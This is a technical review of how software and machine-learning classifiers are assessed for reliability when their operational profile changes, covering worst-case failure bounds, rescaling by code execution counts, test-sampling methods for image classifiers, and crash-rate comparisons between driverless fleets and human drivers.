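Loebl (2013), in *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, recalls reviewing a claim for the US nuclear regulator between 2008 and 2010. A company argued that its software could be used in new power reactors because it had run for four or five decades without a failure. Seven installations running for 50 years each would provide the 3 million hours needed for SIL 2, but only if the software had never changed and the new reactors would use it in the same way.

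In the same discussion, Bishop (2013) warned in *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"* that a radically different profile can greatly increase the failure rate, but added that old evidence can be rescaled for a new profile if certain assumptions hold.

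## Bounds that hold when the profile changes, 1996 to the present

Bishop's rescaling starts from an upper limit on a program's failure rate. Bishop and Bloomfield derived this limit in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction* (1996), using only the number of faults in the program at the start and the amount of use since. Nobody knows how often each undiscovered fault will cause a failure, so they assigned every fault the worst possible rate.

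### The worst rate a fault can have

Suppose a fault makes a program fail on any one test with probability *p*, and programmers remove it the first time it does so. It survives *T* tests with probability (1 − *p*)ᵀ, so its expected contribution to the probability of failure on the next test is *p*(1 − *p*)ᵀ. After 1,000 tests, for example:

| *p* | Chance that the fault survives | Expected contribution |
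|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00004 | 0.0000004 |
| 0.001 | 0.37 | 0.00037 |
| 0.0001 | 0.90 | 0.00009 |

The tests almost certainly expose a fault that often causes failures, and a fault that rarely causes them does little harm if it survives. The worst fault lies in between. Setting the derivative with respect to *p* to zero gives *p* = 1/(*T* + 1), and substituting this value gives

$$p(1-p)^T \le \frac{1}{T}\left(1+\frac{1}{T}\right)^{-(T+1)} < \frac{1}{eT}$$

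because (1 + 1/*T*) to the power *T* + 1 is always greater than *e*, about 2.718. If the program started with *N* faults and no two of them fail on the same input, which is the worst case, their contributions add up:

$$\theta(T) < \frac{N}{eT}$$

A program that started with ten faults therefore has an expected failure probability below 0.0037 after 1,000 tests.

The derivation assumes that the operational profile stays the same, testers notice every failure, programmers correct the fault at once, and a correction does not change how often the other faults cause failures. Bishop and Bloomfield relax the assumption of immediate correction in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (2002). If programmers correct each fault only after it has caused *d* failures, the limit becomes *Nd*/(*eT*).

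The limit applies to an average over many possible programs. A single fault with *p* = 1/*T* survives in 37 percent of cases and then contributes 1/*T*, nearly three times the limit; otherwise it contributes nothing. With many faults, such differences largely cancel. The failure probability of a program that started with 100 faults, all with this worst rate, would exceed the limit about half the time, but rarely by more than a quarter.

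A fault count alone is a poor guide to the failure rate, but together with the amount of use, it puts an upper limit on the expected rate. If a program has five remaining faults, then after ten more years of use with prompt repairs, its expected rate is below 0.19 failures a year, whichever of Adams's classes the faults belong to.

The assessor still has to estimate *N* before testing, and Bishop and Bloomfield say it is difficult to show that the estimate is accurate. If testers find more than *N* faults, the limit was wrong, and the theory has no standard way to update it. The theory is most useful when *N* is less than one, for example when developers can justify a 90 percent chance that a small safety program has no dangerous fault. The probability that the program never fails dangerously is then at least 0.9 under any profile, because a program without dangerous faults cannot fail dangerously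 however people use it. But convincing evidence for that 90 percent is hard to find.

*Software Reliability Evaluation*, a chapter of a British defence manual, also bases the limit on a stable operating environment. Bishop uses field data from a commercial telephone switch to show what can happen when the environment changes. The switch's reliability dropped suddenly after about a tenth of a year of use, possibly because field trials ended and full operation began.

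### Rescaling by how often code runs

*Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) extends the limit to a new profile. It describes a profile by how often the program runs each segment, a stretch of code without branches. Let *r*ⱼ be the average number of times segment *j* runs per test and *r*′ⱼ the number of times it runs per use under the new profile.

Bishop assumes that each fault lies in a single segment and causes failures in proportion to how often that segment runs. A fault in segment *j* then contributes at most *r*′ⱼ/*r*ⱼ times as much as before. He also assumes that every line of code is equally likely to contain a fault, so a segment with *L*ⱼ of the program's *L* lines contains a given fault with probability *L*ⱼ/*L*. Averaging over the segments gives the scale factor:

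$$S=\sum_j \frac{L_j}{L}\,\frac{r'_j}{r_j}$$

The limit under the new profile is *S* × *N*/(*eT*).

In Bishop's smallest example, a program runs an opening segment and then one of two branches. Each of the three segments has ten lines.

| Segment | Tested 50/50, used 99/1: new rate ÷ tested rate | Tested 99/1, used 50/50: new rate ÷ tested rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | 1 | 1 |
| Branch 1 | 0.99 ÷ 0.5 = 1.98 | 0.5 ÷ 0.99 = 0.505 |
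| Branch 2 | 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02 | 0.5 ÷ 0.01 = 50 |
| Average (*S*) | 1 | 17.2 |

The two cases use the same pair of profiles, with the testing and usage profiles swapped, so the distance between the profiles is the same in both. But only the uneven tests leave a branch that users might run far more often than testers did. For a program with ten faults and 1,000 tests, the limit stays at 0.0037 in the first case and rises to 0.063 in the second, where the tests are uneven.

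The earlier program with 50 faults in its ordering screens and 50 in its reporting screens makes it possible to compare the rescaled limit with actual failure rates. After 20 hours of testing, the limit under an unchanged profile is 100/(20*e*), or 1.84 failures an hour. If both sets of screens have the same amount of code and it runs in proportion to the time people spend on them, the results for a customer who divides the time equally are:

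| Testers' time on ordering | Scale factor | Rescaled limit, failures per hour | Customer's actual failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.84 | 1.35 |
| 65% | 1.10 | 2.02 | 1.60 |
| 80% | 1.56 | 2.87 | 2.45 |
| 95% | 5.26 | 9.68 | 4.21 |

In the last row, the testers saw only 0.62 failures an hour. The rescaled limit is more than twice the customer's rate, but the vendor can use it to detect a problem that isn't apparent from the test results.

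An engineer who knows nothing about future use can replace each *r*′ⱼ with the largest number of times the segment could run per use. For the program tested 99/1, this gives a maximum factor of 34. This factor is higher than any real profile could produce because it assumes every use takes both branches. A segment that never ran in testing would make the factor infinite, so Bishop gives it a nominal test rate of 1/(*eT*), which corresponds to a fault that causes a failure every time the segment runs.

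Testing modules separately can also reduce the factor. Suppose testers gave the program 1,000 tests divided 99/1, so that the rare branch ran ten times, and then ran that branch another 490 times by itself. The branch has now run 500 times, as it would have if the 1,000 tests had been split evenly, and the factor for even use falls from 17.2 to 0.84. This treats a run in isolation as equivalent to a run inside the program, which may not be true if the rest of the program supplies unusual data.

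### Fair tests

In the example tested 50/50, the factor is 1 for any split between the branches, because whatever one branch gains the other loses. Bishop calls such tests "fair". They divide the runs at each decision in proportion to the amount of code reachable only through each branch.

Bishop's larger example has 170 lines and three decisions. The first leads either to a branch of 30 lines or to the remaining 140, so fair tests take the short branch 3 times in 17. The next two decisions divide the remaining runs in the same way, in ratios of 10 to 110 and then 10 to 90. Bishop calculates a factor of exactly 1 for users who always take the shortest path, users who always take the longest, and users who choose evenly at every decision.

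Loops and shared subroutines prevent this balance in real programs. If users make a loop repeat more often than the testers did, all the code inside it runs more often and nothing else runs less to compensate. Running each loop the maximum number of times in testing would help, since users could then only reduce how often the code runs. When several parts of a program call the same subroutine, a change in one caller upsets the balance for all of them.

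Decisions may also depend on each other. Suppose fair tests need the condition *a* > 10 to be true half the time and a later condition, *a* > 20, to be true 90 percent of the time. No set of inputs can meet both requirements, because *a* exceeds 10 whenever it exceeds 20.

Bishop therefore advises against replacing realistic tests with nearly fair ones, and adds that nobody had evaluated the theory's assumptions on realistic programs. He recommends extra tests for the code that realistic tests run least. The vendor can also calculate the maximum factor before accepting the program, and update the limit by recording how often each segment runs in service.

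### A reactor trip program

Bishop tried the theory on a program from an earlier experiment that calculates a reactor's power from sensor readings and decides whether to shut the reactor down. He ran it 10,000 times with each of three kinds of random input. Uniform inputs made all sensor values equally likely, central inputs favoured the middle of each range, and extreme inputs favoured the ends. Counting how often each segment ran gave these scale factors:

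| Inputs in testing | Uniform in use | Extreme in use | Central in use | Maximum for any use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.00 | 1.21 | 0.90 | 6.6 |
| Extreme | 3.20 | 1.00 | 6.17 | 10.0 |
| Central | 114.86 | 345.97 | 1.00 | 1,059.3 |

Much of the program checks for out-of-range readings. Central inputs seldom reach those checks, and they never ran 6 of the 140 reachable segments. The program has 12 known faults, so the limit after 10,000 tests is 0.00044. If the tests used central inputs and the reactor then supplied extreme ones, the limit would rise to 0.15, too high to be useful to anyone relying on the program. Test inputs slightly biased towards extreme values gave the lowest maximum factor, 5.0.

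The factor of 346 may even be too low. Bishop gives the nominal rate for the six untested segments as 0.00037, but 1/(*eT*) for 10,000 tests is 0.000037. If he used the larger number in the calculation, the factors for central tests are too small.

To compare the limits with real faults, Bishop activated the 12 faults one at a time and measured how often each caused a failure under each kind of input. From these rates he calculated the expected failure probability after any number of tests, with and without a change of inputs. Changing from central to uniform inputs greatly raised the failure probability, which still stayed within the rescaled limit. The opposite change lowered the failure probability.

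These calculations of what testing and repair would achieve assumed perfect repairs and a known number of faults. If the profile does not change, algebra guarantees that the calculated curve stays below *N*/(*eT*), so that part of the comparison is not evidence for the theory. The curves after a change do test the theory, because the measured faults could have been in code that central inputs rarely execute, or could have depended on particular sensor values.

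### The antenna program

The other program Bishop studied was written for the European Space Agency. It has over 10,000 lines, and it reads a description of an antenna array and calculates the array's performance. Pasquini and colleagues had used it in their experiment on growth models. Bishop measured the failure rates of 28 known faults under two profiles that differed in how often various antenna features appeared.

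Testing with the first profile and operating with the second gave a factor of 1.1, and the opposite order gave 3.8. The calculated failure rates again stayed within the rescaled limits, and in the first case the failure rate fell after the change. Bishop could not calculate a maximum factor because parts of the program call themselves with no fixed limit on the number of calls.

These factors are far smaller than 346. Pasquini and colleagues may have found little sensitivity to profile errors partly because this program's commonly and rarely used code changes less from one plausible profile to another than the reactor program's does. An engineer can check whether another program is equally tolerant of profile errors before any failure occurs, by counting how often its segments run.

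### When execution counts mislead

A fault can affect more than one segment. For example, if a program gives a variable the wrong starting value, failures may appear in many places. Bishop expects such faults to reduce the prediction's accuracy only slightly, because the scale factor is an average over the whole program, and a fault that affects every segment should have roughly the average factor.

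Rarely run code might contain more faults than other code because testing has had less chance to expose them. In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield (2003) checked this on the antenna program by comparing how often its 28 faulty segments ran with how often all segments ran. If faults were spread evenly, a difference as large as the one they found would occur by chance 42 percent of the time. This is no sign of an uneven spread, but 28 faults are too few to rule out a moderate one.

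The failure rate can exceed the limit when faults are spread unevenly. In the ordering and reporting example, suppose all 100 faults are in the reporting screens and testers spend 95 of 100 hours on ordering. The rescaled limit is 1.9 failures an hour, but the customer sees 3.7. The limit uses a scale factor of 5.26, the average of 0.53 for ordering and 10 for reporting, but every fault here has a factor of 10. When there are few faults, chance alone can make the spread uneven. If the program tested 99/1 has a single fault, there is a one in three chance that it is in the rare branch, where the factor is 50 instead of 17.2.

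Bishop and Bloomfield also found that the chance of a failure each time a faulty segment ran varied about a hundredfold between faults. The rescaling allows this variation, provided each fault's chance stays the same when the profile changes. The distribution of these chances was similar under both profiles, even though some segments ran ten times more or less often. This is encouraging, but the chances for individual faults could still have changed while the overall distribution stayed similar.

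The most serious weakness of execution counts is that they don't capture the data a segment receives, and a failure can depend on that data. Bishop acknowledges that a fault's failure rate can rise even if its segment runs as often as before. In the extreme case of Ariane 5, the conversion that overflowed had also run in flight on Ariane 4, so execution counts would have given it a factor of about 1 and would not have revealed the risk of overflow. Execution counts cannot be used for neural networks, which have no comparable segments.

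The 2003 work also produced a tighter limit. Each fault's execution rate is the product of many branch probabilities, and products of many random quantities tend towards a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms follow a bell curve. If failure rates are log-normal and σ is the standard deviation of their natural logarithms, the *e* in *N*/(*eT*) can be replaced by 2.5σ when 2.5σ is larger than *e*. Estimates of σ for seven releases of IBM and Stratus software run from about 2.6 to 3.5, which makes the limit two to three times lower. For the antenna program's execution rates, σ was 2.5 under one profile and 2.4 under the other. A change of profile may therefore change which faults matter without much changing the spread of the rates.

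### Confidence after tests without failures

Assessors of a reactor protection system usually have no failures to analyse and may not want to guess the number of faults. At Sizewell B, testers ran 5,000 simulated demands to support the limit of one failure in a thousand. The usual calculation requires each kind of plant incident to make up the same share of the tests as it will of real demands. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) remove this requirement in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*.

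Suppose testers run *n*ᵢ tests on class *i* without a failure, the class will make up a share *q*ᵢ of real demands, and its unknown failure probability is *f*ᵢ. The chance of seeing no failures is at most e^(−Σ*n*ᵢ*f*ᵢ). For a confidence of 1 − α, the assessor considers only failure probabilities that give the observed result a chance of at least α, so

$$\sum_i n_i f_i \le \ln\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

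The assessor then looks for the values of *f*ᵢ that make θ = Σ*q*ᵢ*f*ᵢ as large as possible. The worst case assigns all the failures to the class with the fewest tests for its share of use, which gives

$$\theta \le \max_i\left(\frac{q_i}{n_i}\right)\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

If each class's share of the tests matches its share of use, the upper limit on the failure probability is the usual ln(1/α) divided by the number of tests. Otherwise, that limit is multiplied by the largest ratio of a class's share of use to its share of the tests.

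In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, 3,000 tests in five classes support a limit of 0.001 with 95 percent confidence. One class received only six tests, 0.2 percent of the total. If that class makes up 10.2 percent of real demands, its share is 51 times larger than in testing, and the limit rises to 0.051. Only 59 tests drawn from the real profile would support the same limit, because the surplus tests in the other classes no longer count. An exact calculation gives 0.040, because the formula overstates the limit when a class has few tests.

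Adding relatively few tests of rare classes protects a reliability claim against changes in the profile. If any class's share could be up to ten percentage points higher than expected, adding 300 tests to the rare class reduces the worst factor from 51 to 2.3. Adding 300 to each class, which increases the total by half, preserves the original limit. For a system with 50 very rare classes, a minimum of five tests each would add at most 250 to the 4,600 needed for 99 percent confidence that the probability of failure per demand is no more than 0.001. Each of those classes could then make up as much as 0.11 percent of demands without weakening the claim. Guaranteeing the claim for every possible profile would require 4,600 tests of each class, or 230,000 for 50 classes.

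Bishop and Povyakalo also apply the method to code segments. Unlike Bishop's earlier theory, it needs no fault count and gives a confidence level, but it uses the worst segment instead of an average. For the program tested with a 99/1 split between branches and then used evenly, the factor is 50, compared with 17.2 under the earlier theory. Even with "fair" 50/50 tests, the factor is about 2 when one branch gets nearly all the use.

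An earlier formula by Ehrenberger multiplies ln(1/α) by the sum of *q*ᵢ²/*n*ᵢ. Bishop and Povyakalo show that it can give a false sense of safety. In their example, it produces about 0.006, well below the exact limit of 0.040. They print 0.002, apparently because they left out the logarithm.

For continuous operation, hours replace tests in the formula, so a vendor could try to rescale a proven-in-use record. Suppose 500 of the half million failure-free hours in Ladkin's sensor example were at high temperatures, and the new plant spends a tenth of its time at them. That share is 100 times larger than in the record, so the limit on the failure rate, with 99 percent confidence, becomes one failure in about 1,100 hours. The sensor actually fails every two weeks, or about 340 hours, because its fault depends on repeated high temperatures without a restart. Rescaling would still mislead the customer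 because classes based on temperature alone combine harmless hours with dangerous ones.

### Profiles given as ranges

Assessors who are unsure of the profile can include that uncertainty in the calculation. *Reliability assessment of service-based software under operational profile uncertainty* (Pietrantuono, Popov and Russo, 2020) uses two-stage Bayesian inference to do this for web services. The assessor must divide the inputs into classes. Pietrantuono, Popov and Russo discuss both a profile that differs from the one used in testing and one that keeps changing. City, University of London presents the paper as a way to use operating records that assessors otherwise ignore when the records don't meet IEC 61508's requirement for a similar environment.

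Other work uses uncertainty about the profile to decide what to test. *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) looks for a testing plan that does reasonably well over a range of profiles, because the best plan for one can do badly for another. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) updates its models when the operating environment changes, finds the classes of input most sensitive to these changes, and tests those classes further.

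Usage logs can supply the ranges. *Sensitivity of Website Reliability to Usage Profile Changes* (2007) extracts both a usage chain and its uncertainty from a web server's logs. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026), which assesses systems built from several language models, uses a simpler rule. If *m* of *M* logged demands belong to a class, the expected share of that class lies between *m*/(*M* + *s*) and (*m* + *s*)/(*M* + *s*), where *s* is a small number representing the weight of prior opinion. With *s* = 2 and 98 logged demands, a class that appears ten times has a share between 0.10 and 0.12, and one that never appears has a share between 0 and 0.02. With the upper limit of 0.02, Bishop and Povyakalo's formula requires 92 failure-free tests of the unseen class to support a limit of 0.001 with 99 percent confidence. The rule covers only classes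 that the assessor has listed.

Tunctürk and colleagues had no usage log for their case study, in which three models read chemical safety pages and a majority vote decides which hazard statements apply. They assumed that 20 percent of the substances would have a single hazard statement, and calculated a failure probability between 0.036 and 0.062. When they let that share vary from 5 to 35 percent, the range widened to between 0.029 and 0.067. Uncertainty about the models' failure rates therefore mattered more than uncertainty about usage, unlike in the earlier example with two operations. The limit on the effect of a profile error is small here because the failure probabilities of the two kinds of substance differ by at most 0.07. Moving 15 percent of the demands from one kind to the other changes the total by at most about 0.01.

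All these methods also work only if the program stays the same while the profile changes. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) therefore applies its conservative limits for self-driving cars only between significant software updates or changes in operating environment, unless assessors use more general models that account for such changes.

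## Usage profiles for image classifiers and self-driving cars, 2018 to 2026

A self-driving car recognises pedestrians and traffic signs with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers learned from examples. The network runs much the same calculations on every image, so engineers cannot describe its usage with Bishop's execution counts.

### What a trained classifier changes

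A classifier assigns each input to a class, such as "stop sign". If a wrong class counts as a failure, the formula for the probability of failure on demand, θ, applies unchanged. The profile matters at least as much as it does for ordinary software. In *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2019) call it meaningless to test a neural network without considering where it will operate. They cite a theorem that no learning method is better than any other when averaged over all possible contexts.

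Musa's list of operations is much less useful here. A traffic sign classifier has only one operation, classifying an image. Listing each type of sign separately would give more entries, but the failure probability for stop signs would still vary with the light, the weather and the camera angle.

Testers also can't rely on Musa's equivalence classes, in which one input stands for many similar ones. A network may classify a photograph correctly but misclassify a copy with changes too small for a person to notice. Researchers call such a copy an adversarial example.

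Repairs are less predictable too. Growth models assume that programmers can remove one fault without changing the others, but engineers usually repair a classifier by retraining it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, grouped a handwritten-digit classifier's mistakes into clusters of similar images and retrained it on most of one cluster. Accuracy rose by an average of 67 percentage points on the rest of that cluster and by 21 points on other clusters. In some of their other experiments, retraining made the classifier worse overall.

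### Dividing the input space into cells

*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt to combine a usage profile with tests of nearly identical inputs. Its main example, from a Siemens Mobility challenge, uses points in a square instead of images. Each point belongs to one of two classes, which could stand for red and green traffic lights.

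The method first divides a square with sides of length 1 into cells so small that every point in a cell should have the same correct class. The closest recorded points of different classes are 0.004013 apart, so the cells are 0.004 wide, which gives 250 × 250, or 62,500, cells.

They then estimate each cell's probability in use by kernel density estimation, which replaces every recorded point with a small, smooth hill and adds the hills together. A cell's probability is the height of the combined surface at the cell's centre multiplied by the cell's area. The recorded points do not need labels for this step.

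Next they estimate how often the classifier fails within each cell by running it on random points there. They take the correct class from any recorded point in the cell. If the cell has no recorded points, they use the classifier's own most common answer. If the cell contains recorded points of both classes, they assume the classifier always fails there.

Finally, they multiply each cell's probability in use by its failure probability and add the results to get θ, as in the invoicing example but with thousands of cells instead of three operations.

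Zhao and colleagues tried the method on three sets of points and two image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small photographs).

| Data | Error on ordinary test set | Average failure probability, all cells equal | Estimated θ, cells weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens points | 1.8% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse points | 8.0% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense points | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
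| MNIST | 2.4% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR10 | 8.5% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

The weights change the estimate most for MNIST, reducing it by almost two-thirds. They raise the estimate for the Siemens points, because many recorded points lie near the boundary between the classes, where the classifier makes most of its mistakes.

More worryingly, the ordinary test error for the sparse points is ten times the method's result. The method assumes that the recorded points represent real use, and if the test points do too, their error rate already estimates θ. Zhao and colleagues attribute the low cell figures to robust classifiers, whose answers stay the same when the input changes slightly.

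Empty cells could also explain the gap. If there were 10,000 recorded points, at least 52,500 of the 62,500 cells would be empty, and in those cells the method checks the classifier against its own answers. If the classifier is wrong on 90 percent of an empty cell, the method takes the wrong class as correct and estimates a failure probability of 10 percent. The gap is largest for the sparse points and smallest for the dense ones, as one would expect if the method were missing failures in empty cells.

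The method also gives far too narrow a margin of error. For the Siemens points, the 97.5 percent upper limit on θ is 0.004899, barely above the estimate of 0.004891. Zhao and colleagues treat the errors in all the cells as independent, which they admit is hard to justify. Each hill in their density estimate is many times wider than a cell, so neighbouring cells have nearly the same error. Suppose 1,000 cells contribute equally to θ and the probability of each is uncertain by 10 percent. Then θ is uncertain by 0.3 percent if the errors are independent, because they mostly cancel, but by 10 percent if they all go in the same direction.

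### From points to images

An MNIST digit has 784 pixels (28 × 28), so dividing the brightness of each pixel into just two intervals would create about 10²³⁶ cells. Zhao and colleagues therefore used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. They estimated the density of these numbers, 8 for each digit and 16 for each photograph, and tested only the most probable cells.

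This meant 170,000 cells for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR10. At the speeds they report, testing the cells one at a time would take about 20 hours for MNIST and 43 for CIFAR10. They suggest that a cautious assessor could assume the classifier always fails in the untested cells. If those cells made up 1 percent of use, this would add 0.01 to θ and rule out any claim of one failure in 1,000.

In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) test a random sample instead. They weight each recorded image by its estimated density, pick images at random, and estimate how often the classifier fails on slightly altered versions of each one. These failures can be very rare, so they estimate the failure probability in stages. If one altered image in ten passes each stage, six stages are enough to estimate a probability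 of one in a million. The estimate of θ is the weighted average of the failure probabilities for the sampled images.

These weights can count frequency of use twice. If the recorded images already appear as often as they do in use, a random sample of them needs no weights. Suppose common images make up 90 percent of use and never fail, while rare images make up 10 percent and fail one time in ten, so θ is 0.01. If the two kinds occupy equal parts of the compressed space, the common images have nine times the density. Among 100 recorded images, 90 then have a weight of 9 and 10 have a weight of 1, which gives an estimate of 0.0012 instead of 0.01. The weights would be correct if engineers had collected images evenly from the whole space.

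Dong and colleagues also applied the method to a simulated underwater vehicle that had to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its own docking cage, and to a real ground vehicle that had to recognise five traffic signs. They compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which includes deliberately altered images. Adversarial training lowered the estimated failure probability for the underwater vehicle. For the ground vehicle, it reduced average precision, a measure of accuracy on unaltered images, from 0.98 to about 0.81. They warn that such a loss can make a classifier less reliable even if it resists small changes better.

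### Checking an estimated density

The two papers state assumptions that may not hold. Recorded images may not represent actual use, because engineers often collect similar numbers of each class for training. Inputs may not be evenly spread within a cell, because natural changes, such as those in lighting, follow their own pattern. The method also requires the classifier to do better than random guessing in every cell, which may not be true in the cells where it performs worst.

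A more basic objection is that the density is an unverified estimate. Testers can check whether a classifier recognised a stop sign, but they can't look up the true probability of a particular image. Dong and colleagues reply that their method doesn't depend on any one way of estimating the density, so engineers can substitute a better one later. They add that the final margin of error includes the uncertainty in the density. Collecting images for the profile is also manageable because they don't need labels, and engineers can update the estimate during operation.

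This answers part of the objection, because more unlabelled images reduce the sampling error in the density. But in the version for images, Dong and colleagues leave the density's uncertainty out of the margin of error, on the grounds that it is small if the estimate is fairly reliable, and the reliability of the estimate is what is in dispute. Even if they included this uncertainty, the margin would not cover a systematic error. For example, their autoencoder blurs the background of underwater scenes. If murky water causes failures, a clear image and a murky one could have the same eight numbers but very different failure probabilities.

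In 2026 Zhao, first author of the earlier of the two papers, proposed the better check of whether a profile helps predict failures in later operation. For example, an assessor could estimate θ from January's images and compare the result with a labelled sample from February. Zhao also warns that a small difference in pixels does not by itself show that two images are the same demand, and that assessors need evidence of how often each variation occurs. The same problem arises with differently worded requests to a language model.

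### Labelling a few images from the field

Engineers who have a large collection of images from actual use don't need to estimate a density, because the collection is a sample from the profile. Their main difficulty is labelling the images. In an example from Li and colleagues, a hospital wants to know how well a foreign company's classifier will recognise tumours in the hospital's patients. It can easily collect scans, but confirming whether a tumour is malignant may require a biopsy.

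The simplest solution is to label a random sample. Li and colleagues tried to choose a more representative one, using the outputs of the network's last layer before its answer. They divided each output's range into 20 intervals and looked for a sample whose outputs fell into these intervals in the same proportions as the whole collection's. They started with 30 random images, then repeatedly compared 300 random groups of five and added the group that brought the sample's proportions closest to the collection's.

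In their 20 experiments, this method needed 38 to 71 percent as many labels as random sampling for the same precision, and about half as many on average. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, 180 labels gave a standard error of a little over 2 percentage points, compared with about 3.3 for random sampling. The reduction in labels was smallest for a digit classifier that was already 98.7 percent accurate.

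Li and colleagues also divided the images by the classifier's confidence in its answers and labelled more of the doubtful ones. When the training and field images matched, this needed only 20 to 38 percent as many labels as random sampling. When they trained the classifiers on digits with swapped labels, such as 7s marked as 1s, it needed about three to four times as many labels as random sampling. A badly trained classifier can be confident in wrong answers, so its confidence is least useful in the cases where the hospital has the greatest need for the test.

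A representative sample of an accurate classifier's inputs contains few failures for engineers to study. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) therefore introduces DeepEST, which looks for failures while still estimating accuracy. After a random first image, it spends about 80 percent of its picks on images that the classifier seems likely to misclassify, because its confidence is low or because they differ from its training images. The other picks are random. DeepEST corrects the estimate for this uneven selection with the same principle as importance sampling, so a failure counts for less if the method was more likely to pick that image.

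On a digit classifier that was wrong on 0.95 percent of images, the confidence-based version of DeepEST found an average of 45 failures with 200 labels, compared with 2 for random sampling. A version that combined confidence with distance from the training images gave the most consistent estimates. Random sampling would have needed about 8 times as many labels to match its precision on one digit classifier and about 17 times as many on the other. But the combined version was less precise than random sampling on two of the three photograph classifiers.

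The correction can make an estimate unstable. In a collection of 10,000 images, DeepEST finds confident mistakes almost only through its random picks, so its chance of choosing any particular one at a given step is about 0.2/10,000. With 200 labels, finding one such image adds 0.025 to the estimated failure probability, more than twice the digit classifier's true rate. The estimate is still right on average because these jumps are rare, but a hospital will normally run the test only once, and its single estimate may be far off.

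Later comparisons found smaller savings. In the DeepEST experiments, the method of Li and colleagues was less precise than random sampling for three of the five classifiers. *DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) compared eight methods, and with 200 labels most estimated accuracy about as well as random sampling. DeepEST was worse at estimating accuracy but usually found the most failures, averaging 80 among the 200 digits it chose, compared with 15 for random sampling. Picking digits in proportion to the classifier's uncertainty found 70 failures and estimated accuracy about as well as random sampling.

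Zhang and colleagues compared 15 ways of choosing images and other inputs, including sets that differed from the training data. In the classification tasks, random sampling had the lowest average error in estimated accuracy, 1.97 percentage points, while DeepEST's was 22.68. However, Zhang and colleagues seem to have left out DeepEST's correction. For one digit classifier with a true error rate of 5.1 percent, DeepEST chose sets in which the classifier got 30 percent of the images wrong, and the reported error of 25.6 points is close to the difference between those two rates.

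Machine learning researchers study the same problem under the name active testing. *Fault-Tolerant Evaluation for Sample-Efficient Model Performance Estimators* (2026) describes a method by Kossen and colleagues that gives more precise estimates without bias, but has to retrain additional models as labels arrive.

Random sampling is a sensible default for an assessor who only needs a failure rate. The more elaborate methods are worth the effort when engineers also want failures to learn from. None of these methods can correct an unrepresentative collection. If the hospital buys a new scanner, its old images may no longer represent the ones the classifier now receives, however well the hospital chooses which to label.

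### Permitted conditions and their frequencies

The developers of a self-driving car define its operational design domain, the conditions in which it is designed to drive. A domain might include city streets with speed limits up to 45 miles an hour, by day or night, in dry weather or light rain. Zhao points out that a reliability claim needs the probabilities of different routes, weather, traffic and behaviour by other drivers, as well as a list of possible situations.

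Suppose a car crashes once per million miles on dry roads and five times per million in light rain. One fleet drives 1 percent of its miles in rain and another drives 30 percent. The first will have 1.04 crashes per million miles and the second 2.2, although both use the same car and stay within the same domain. The domain excludes snow, so the figure includes no crashes in snow, but it doesn't determine how much of the driving is in rain.

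### Comparing a fleet with human drivers

The operator of a driverless fleet that has driven enough miles can measure the fleet's crash rate without an operational profile. The profile matters when the operator claims the cars are safer than human drivers, because people drive on different roads and at different times than the fleet does.

For example, human drivers might have one crash per million miles on motorways and four on city streets. If they divide their miles equally, their average is 2.5. A driverless taxi fleet that drives 90 percent of its miles on city streets should be compared with a human rate of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.7. If the fleet has two crashes per million miles, its rate is 20 percent below the unadjusted benchmark and 46 percent below the adjusted one. For a fleet that drives 90 percent of its miles on motorways, the adjusted benchmark is 1.3, and the same crash rate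 would be 54 percent above it. This calculation applies Brown and Lipow's reweighting to the human crash rates, using the fleet's share of miles on each type of road as the weights.

Most published comparisons of this kind concern Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises one that covers 7.1 million miles and corrects for vehicle type, road type and crashes that people do not report. Waymo had 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes than the human benchmark and 80 percent fewer crashes with reported injuries. Another comparison used insurance claims over 25.3 million miles and two human benchmarks, one for all drivers and one for drivers of the latest vehicles with modern driver assistance:

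| Human benchmark | Reduction in property damage claims | Reduction in bodily injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| All drivers | 88% | 92% |
| Drivers of the latest vehicles | 86% | 90% |

The change of benchmark moves each result by only two percentage points, but it raises Waymo's injury claim rate relative to the human rate by a quarter, from 8 to 10 percent. The figures imply that drivers of the latest vehicles made roughly 14 percent fewer property claims and 20 percent fewer injury claims than drivers in general.

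This adjustment accounts for the vehicles people drive, but not for which roads they use or when they drive. Insurance data can partly account for location. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes an earlier study of insurance claims that matched the human benchmark to zip codes and also found large reductions. But matching by zip code does not account for the type of road or the time of day.

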